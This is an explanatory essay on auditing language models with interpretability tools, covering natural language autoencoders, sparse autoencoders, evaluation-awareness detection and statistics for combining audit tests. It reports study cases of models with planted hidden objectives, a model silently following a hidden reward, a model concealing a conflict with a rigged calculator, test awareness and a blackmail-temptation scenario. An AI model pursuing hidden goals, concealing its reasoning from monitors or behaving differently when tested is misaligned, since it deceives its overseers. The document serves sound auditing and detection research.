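This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by another model, so that it would start out writing ordinary prose. To check whether the two copies had then developed a private code, they paraphrased the texts, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text.

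NLAs did better than the SAE on the hidden objective. With just an NLA and the ability to talk to the model, agents could identify the cause without seeing any training data. In a typical success, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found NLA texts that described this as a known bias of reward models. The comparison slightly favors NLAs because the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model and inherited its knowledge of the Oxford documents, but an auditor of a real model could also start from a copy. The results also depended on the layer. Texts from a later layer's NLAs mentioned individual preferences but not reward models, much like the SAE results.

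The texts can also be false. For a passage about Korean history, an NLA's text named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check the texts' claims against the passages. The model found that a substantial share were false, and this share stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were true more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were true more often than isolated ones. Removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but this difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

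These checks cover only claims about the text the model was reading. Auditors care more about claims such as "the model suspects a test", which can't be checked against any passage. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic treats the verbalizer's consistent mention of a concept as solid evidence that the activations represent it. That is plausible, but the evidence that repeated claims are more likely to be true comes from claims about the text, which are the easiest to verify.

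Other methods can sometimes help check what an NLA's texts suggest. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLA's texts referred to Russian long before the answer began. This led the team to suspect that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and they then found such examples. In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The texts suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this. The texts also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team took this as a sign that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. The attribution graph can't confirm that interpretation.

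The researchers also edited the texts and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into steering directions. In one test, the model's instructions rewarded even numbers and a user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text, and steering with the resulting direction produced more odd numbers than steering with a random one. This is good evidence that the text had captured something the model used. However, the model's behavior in this setup was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

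For evaluation awareness, the team sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if the text produced for any of them referred to a test. This flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never mentioned a test. It also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. Because one text is enough to flag a response, even a low error rate can produce many false flags. If the method wrongly flagged one text in 1,000, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of responses. The rates are therefore more useful for comparisons than as estimates of how often the model recognizes a test. The comparisons mostly came out as expected. Steering toward evaluation awareness raised the rate, steering away lowered it, and more realistic prompts tended to lower it.

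In a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, test awareness appeared less often in the NLA's texts than in what the model itself wrote. The 50 sampled tokens could easily have missed a short remark in a long response. But the NLA's texts did not show awareness even next to the places where the model wrote that it was in a test. Those statements gave the auditors something close to a known answer, so a low NLA reading is weak evidence that a model is unaware of a test.

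It is also unclear what makes the texts believable. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tests NLAs that start out with either plausible descriptions or implausible ones, such as a claim that a baking recipe is about dogs. Training raised plausibility only from 0.08% to 0.7% for the implausible group and lowered it from 21% to 7.6% for the plausible one. If the same happens in larger models, the texts are readable and sensible more because of the summaries used at the start than because of training to reconstruct activations. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own tests, by contrast, the texts became more informative with training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%.

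## How an audit should weigh conflicting results

An auditor has to decide what the claim is before weighing the evidence for it, because methods that disagree may be testing different claims. For the same reason, counting how many methods support each side won't settle the disagreement.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the experiments had shown. For example, researchers may train a classifier to read a concept from a model's activations and then report that the model "encodes" the concept, which suggests that the model also uses it. This pilot study depended on judgments about how people understand verbs like "encodes".

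| Claim | Main evidence | Result with little bearing on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "This feature detects X" | False alarms and misses on new inputs | Steering the feature has no effect |
| "This feature causes X" | Changes to the feature within its natural range, with matched controls | The feature is also active without X |
| "The model lacks X" | A search across many inputs, layers and methods | One feature labeled "X" stays silent |

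### What a feature detects

A detector for X can be active when X is absent (a false alarm) or inactive when X is present (a miss). The usual check asks people whether a label fits the top-activating examples, so it can reveal only false alarms. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate the problem in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with a made-up neuron that responds to pets. They test four labels on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

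| Label | Activating pictures that fit the label | Pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose a neuron activates for all pictures of pets and no others. The share of activating pictures that fit the label can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", which is too broad. The share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron can't distinguish "pet" from "dog", which is too narrow. Only overlap is higher for "pet" than for both alternatives. It is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

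The researchers then checked whether each of 18 measures fell when they made an accurate label too narrow or too broad. Five passed both tests, including overlap and correlation. AUROC failed, as did correlation on a mix of top and random examples, the method the GPT-4 study had used to score its neuron labels. The researchers also recommend testing a label on data that the labeler has not seen.

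*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives each label four scores, because one score can't show why a label failed. *Clarity* measures whether texts written to fit the label activate the feature more than random texts do. *Responsiveness* is based on a similar comparison among natural texts, with a language model judging which ones express the concept. *Purity* falls when texts without the concept also strongly activate the feature. *Faithfulness* measures whether steering the feature makes the model write about the concept.

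One feature, for example, responded to the idiom "under someone's belt" but was labeled "belt". Its Responsiveness and Purity were high, but its Clarity was low because texts written about belts did not activate it strongly. A polysemantic feature whose label covers only its main trigger tends to have low Purity instead.

Clarity and Responsiveness both equal |2P − 1|, where P is the share of pairs in which the text with the concept has the higher activation. P is essentially AUROC, so these scores share its weakness. Suppose the pet neuron is labeled "dog" but is equally active on 10 dogs and 10 cats, and silent on 980 other pictures. Each dog picture beats 980 of the 990 pictures without dogs, so P is 0.99 and Responsiveness is 0.98. But half the pictures that activate the neuron show cats, so Purity is only 0.5. High Responsiveness is therefore weak support for a label with low Purity.

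### What a feature causes

Faithfulness is the only causal score in the set. It equals (R_max − R₀)/(1 − R₀), where R₀ is the share of continuations about the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R_max is the highest share at any steering strength tested. If steering raises the share from 2% to 20%, the score is 0.18/0.98, or about 0.18. SAE features in Gemma 2 2B averaged about 0.17, and neurons averaged 0.01.

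The score uses the best steering strength, so it measures what a feature can do rather than what it normally does. It also compares steering against switching the feature off, not against a random direction. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the steered text still made sense, and that the score is poorly suited to features that suppress a concept.

A claim about normal use needs smaller changes and better controls. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for features that start translation. In both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B, they found 22 SAE features that were reliably active in four settings with different combinations of languages. They then doubled each feature's activation or set it to zero, and measured translation quality. The unmodified models scored between 63 and 78 on this measure in these settings.

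If a feature starts translation, doubling it should raise translation quality and removing it should lower it. In each model, one feature stood out for doing both. In Gemma 2, doubling it raised quality by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and removing it lowered quality by 0.5 to 5.9. The other 21 features are a good matched control because they had passed the same selection. The paper describes their effects as small or inconsistent, which fits the Gemma 2 results well. In Gemma 3, the top feature stood out less clearly because at least three others had smaller effects in the expected directions in all four settings.

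Another Gemma 3 feature shows why it helps to change a feature in both directions. Removing it lowered quality by 10 to 20 points, more than removing any other feature, so a researcher using only ablation would have called it the most important translation feature. But doubling it also lowered quality, which suggests that the model works badly whenever this feature is far from its usual value. The size of the increase matters too, because for the two features that passed, the benefit usually peaked at two to three times the natural activation and then leveled off or reversed.

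### What a model lacks

Auditors need to search most widely when they claim that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective. A feature may be inactive only because no prompt triggered it, like the "dead" features that researchers activated with new prompts. The SAE may also have no feature for the concept.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much SAEs can miss by training them on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, as in real models. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. The directions each design recovered were mostly the common ones. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but we would expect an SAE to miss an objective that matters only in unusual situations.

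Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same and can't be told apart without a magnet. An audit that reports an absence should therefore list the prompts, layers and methods it tried. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends trying several SAE designs, and using supervised methods when the concept is known in advance. A classifier trained on examples of the concept might find it even if an SAE has split it among many features. If all of these methods fail, the failure is stronger evidence of absence the more often they succeed on models known to have the property. Researchers can estimate that success rate by planting the property in models.

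### Comparison with an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found apparent responses in its brain. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance. An auditor who searches through SAE features runs the same risk. Testing 10,000 irrelevant features at the usual 5% threshold will produce about 500 false discoveries.

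*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends repeating the whole analysis on networks with random weights. If b out of B random networks score at least as high as the trained one, then

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, none of which matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applied this test to classifiers that predict the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. The classifiers beat guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 random versions of BERT. BERT's activations may still contain information about sentiment, since the words of a review reveal a lot and even random layers preserve some of that information. But the classifiers' accuracy was not evidence that BERT had *computed* the sentiment. Some representations do pass the test. In the language model Pythia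 160M, the last layers represented the locations of places clearly better than random layers did.

SAE labels often do badly in comparisons between trained and random models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the labels scored about equally well for both. However, features from later layers of the trained models depended less on single tokens than features from the random copies did.

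Korznikov and colleagues restricted the SAE and left the language model intact. In one version, every direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.72. The restriction still lets directions move considerably, since a direction can meet it and have a cosine of 0.6 with another direction at right angles to its starting point. Even so, a good label or a successful edit is weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions a model uses.

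*SAEBench* (2025) reports more favorable results. SAEs from a trained model did much better than those from a random one on most measures that use known concepts, but only slightly better on label scores. An auditor should therefore check that a score is lower for random networks before relying on it. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), an untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on one measure.

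Comparing a trained network with random ones can't settle which of two equally good explanations is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A researcher who removes B finds that A alone produces the right output, and one who removes A finds the same for B. The two explanations are equally simple, so simplicity can't decide between them, but a different intervention can. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 makes the output 1, which an explanation based only on B doesn't predict. The same experiment on B rules out the explanation based only on A. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the explanations.

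Some researchers object that better methods will make this statistical work unnecessary, or that an explanation only has to be useful. The paper argues that many of the better methods are statistical corrections, and that an explanation can also pass a test of usefulness by chance. It exempts exploratory work, which is reasonable because an auditor looking for leads can tolerate many false ones if someone checks them later.

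### Checks for a disagreement

When two methods give conflicting descriptions of a unit, an auditor can work through these checks in order:

1. Repeat both tests with new data and different settings. If one result disappears, it was probably an artifact of the sample or the settings.
2. Run the same tests on random units with similar activity and, if possible, on an untrained copy of the model. If the result appears there too, it is not evidence about this unit.
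3. Reduce the steering strength until the activation is within the range found on real inputs. If the effect disappears, it was an artifact as far as normal use is concerned. It may still matter if an attacker could drive the unit that high.
4. Sort the contexts into groups and test each description in the group where it should apply. If both hold in their own groups, and random units don't show the same pattern, the unit probably has several roles. A description that fails even in its own group is wrong.
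5. Combine the surviving descriptions into one account and use it to predict new cases before testing them.

The last check matters because anyone who divides the contexts in enough ways will find some group that fits almost any description. The same check also covers units whose triggers differ from their effects. If one description keeps predicting when the unit is active and the other keeps predicting how it affects the output, the two descriptions do not conflict.

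The Llama feature for the word "exposure" suits these checks because suppressing it once removed safety advice from a text about chemistry. An auditor could suppress it at moderate strength in many texts about photography and many about safety, and do the same with random features. If the safety advice disappears just as often with random features, the original result was an artifact. If the advice disappears only when this feature is suppressed, even in texts that never use the word "exposure", the feature probably has a role in safety advice as well as in spelling out the word. Under the combined account, suppressing it should then also remove safety advice from texts about other subjects, such as electrical repairs.

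### Whether causal evidence should come first

Munigety (2026) proposes a five-stage method in *From Correlation to Cause*. The researcher writes down hypotheses and criteria for success, extracts candidate features, intervenes on them, repeats the tests under changed conditions, and finally measures how the features would perform as monitors. A feature that correlates with a concept remains a candidate rather than a finding until intervening on it changes behavior as predicted.

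Munigety tried this on GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. For each of 16 names, an SAE produced at least one feature that was much more active when that name was the right answer than when it was the wrong one. On prompts where a feature's name was the answer, removing the feature reduced that name's 3.7-point lead by about 0.7 points. With 15 of these features removed at once, the model was still right on 98% of prompts. Munigety takes this as a sign of redundancy in the model, but the ten most selective features each belonged to a different name, so most of the 15 were irrelevant to any one prompt.

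Among those ten features, more selective features tended to have smaller effects (a correlation of −0.56). That is a good reason not to rank features by selectivity alone, but it is weak evidence of a general pattern, because with only ten features, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

The test with reworded sentences is more informative. The features stayed nearly as active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 points. They still perfectly separated prompts where their name was the answer from prompts that did not contain it. So a feature can lose about half its causal effect without becoming a worse detector.

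Munigety's rule is therefore right for claims about causes but too strict for claims about detection. A feature that reliably accompanies deception would help an auditor detect it even if removing the feature didn't change the model's behavior. The auditor would still need to test the feature on the kinds of input the model will receive, because a correlation can disappear when the inputs change.

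Interventions can also mislead in ways that observation doesn't. Backup components can hide an effect, and extreme steering can create one. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds that causal interpretations, too, often fail on new kinds of input. Even for a claim about what a feature normally causes, an audit should give less weight to steering at ten times the feature's maximum without controls than to careful observation on realistic inputs.

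### Combining two tests

Using several methods with different weaknesses is an old idea. *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (2026) traces it from social science in 1970 to epidemiology in 2016, and notes that the recommendations never included a way to combine the results. An auditor who can estimate each test's error rates can use probability theory to combine them.

Suppose that 5% of models like the one under audit have a hidden objective. Test A detects 70% of such objectives and gives a false alarm on 20% of the other models. Test B detects 50%, with only 5% false alarms. After a positive result from A, the probability of a hidden objective is

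0.05 × 0.70 / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.035 / 0.225 = 15.6%

The table shows the other combinations for 2,000 imaginary models, 100 of which have a hidden objective, assuming that the two tests make their errors independently.

| Results | Models with a hidden objective | Models without one | Probability of a hidden objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A positive, B not yet run | 70 | 380 | 15.6% |
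| A positive, B negative | 35 | 361 | 8.8% |
| A negative, B positive | 15 | 76 | 16.5% |
| Both positive | 35 | 19 | 65% |
| Both negative | 15 | 1,444 | 1.0% |

When A is positive and B is negative, the probability of a hidden objective is higher than the original 5%. B misses half of all hidden objectives, so its negative result can't cancel A's positive one. When A is negative and B is positive, the probability is higher still, at 16.5%, because B rarely gives false alarms. A simple vote would treat both disagreements as ties.

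The 65% depends heavily on the two tests being independent. If B repeats A, perhaps by giving the same evidence to another language model, its result will always match A's, and the probability stays at 15.6%. Partial dependence also lowers the probability. Suppose B still has a 5% false-alarm rate, but all of its false alarms occur on models that A has also wrongly flagged. Both tests are then positive on 95 models without a hidden objective, not 19, and the probability falls to 35/(35 + 95), or 27%, even though each test is as accurate as before. Two methods that use the same SAE, labels or prompts could easily share errors like this.

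In a real audit, none of these numbers would be certain. Researchers can measure detection rates on models with planted objectives, but an objective that arose by itself may be harder to find. The 5% is a judgment, because nobody knows how common hidden objectives are. An auditor should therefore repeat the calculation with other plausible values. For example, if A's false-alarm rate is 40%, a positive result from A raises the probability only to 8.4%.

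### Following up an unlikely danger

A probability of 8.8% means that the model most likely has no hidden objective, but it doesn't mean that the audit should stop. That also depends on what a mistake would cost. Munigety's fifth stage uses the formula

expected cost per case = p(1 − d)M + (1 − p)fF

where p is the probability of a problem, d is the monitor's detection rate, f is its false-alarm rate, M is the cost of a miss, and F is the cost of a false alarm. In his example, a system drafts replies to customers, a mistake costs $50, and an unnecessary review costs $0.42. At those prices, a review is worthwhile whenever the probability of a mistake is above 0.42/50.42, or about 0.8%.

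Munigety also estimates that a monitor built on the GPT-2 features would cut the cost of mistakes by 99%. This estimate is much less convincing. The paper acknowledges that the costs are assumptions, and the features detected which name was the answer, not whether the answer was wrong.

The same reasoning applies to the 8.8%. Suppose a third test, independent of the first two, detects 60% of hidden objectives and gives 2% false alarms. A positive result would raise the probability to 74%, and a negative one would lower it to 3.8%. The chance that the test finds a real hidden objective is 0.088 × 0.6, or about 5%. If finding the objective would prevent the harm, and false alarms cost little, the test is worth running whenever the harm would cost more than about 19 times as much as the test. That condition is easy to meet for a widely used model that might sabotage its users' work. A poor test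 may not be worth running even if it were free, because the auditor would make the same decision after either result.

The auditor should choose the extra tests, and decide which results would end the search, before seeing more data. Someone who keeps testing a harmless model until a test comes out positive will usually get a false alarm. Even ten independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, have a 40% chance of producing at least one. A developer who repeats an unwelcome test until it comes out negative makes the opposite mistake. To avoid both mistakes, the auditor should include every test in the calculation, whatever its result.
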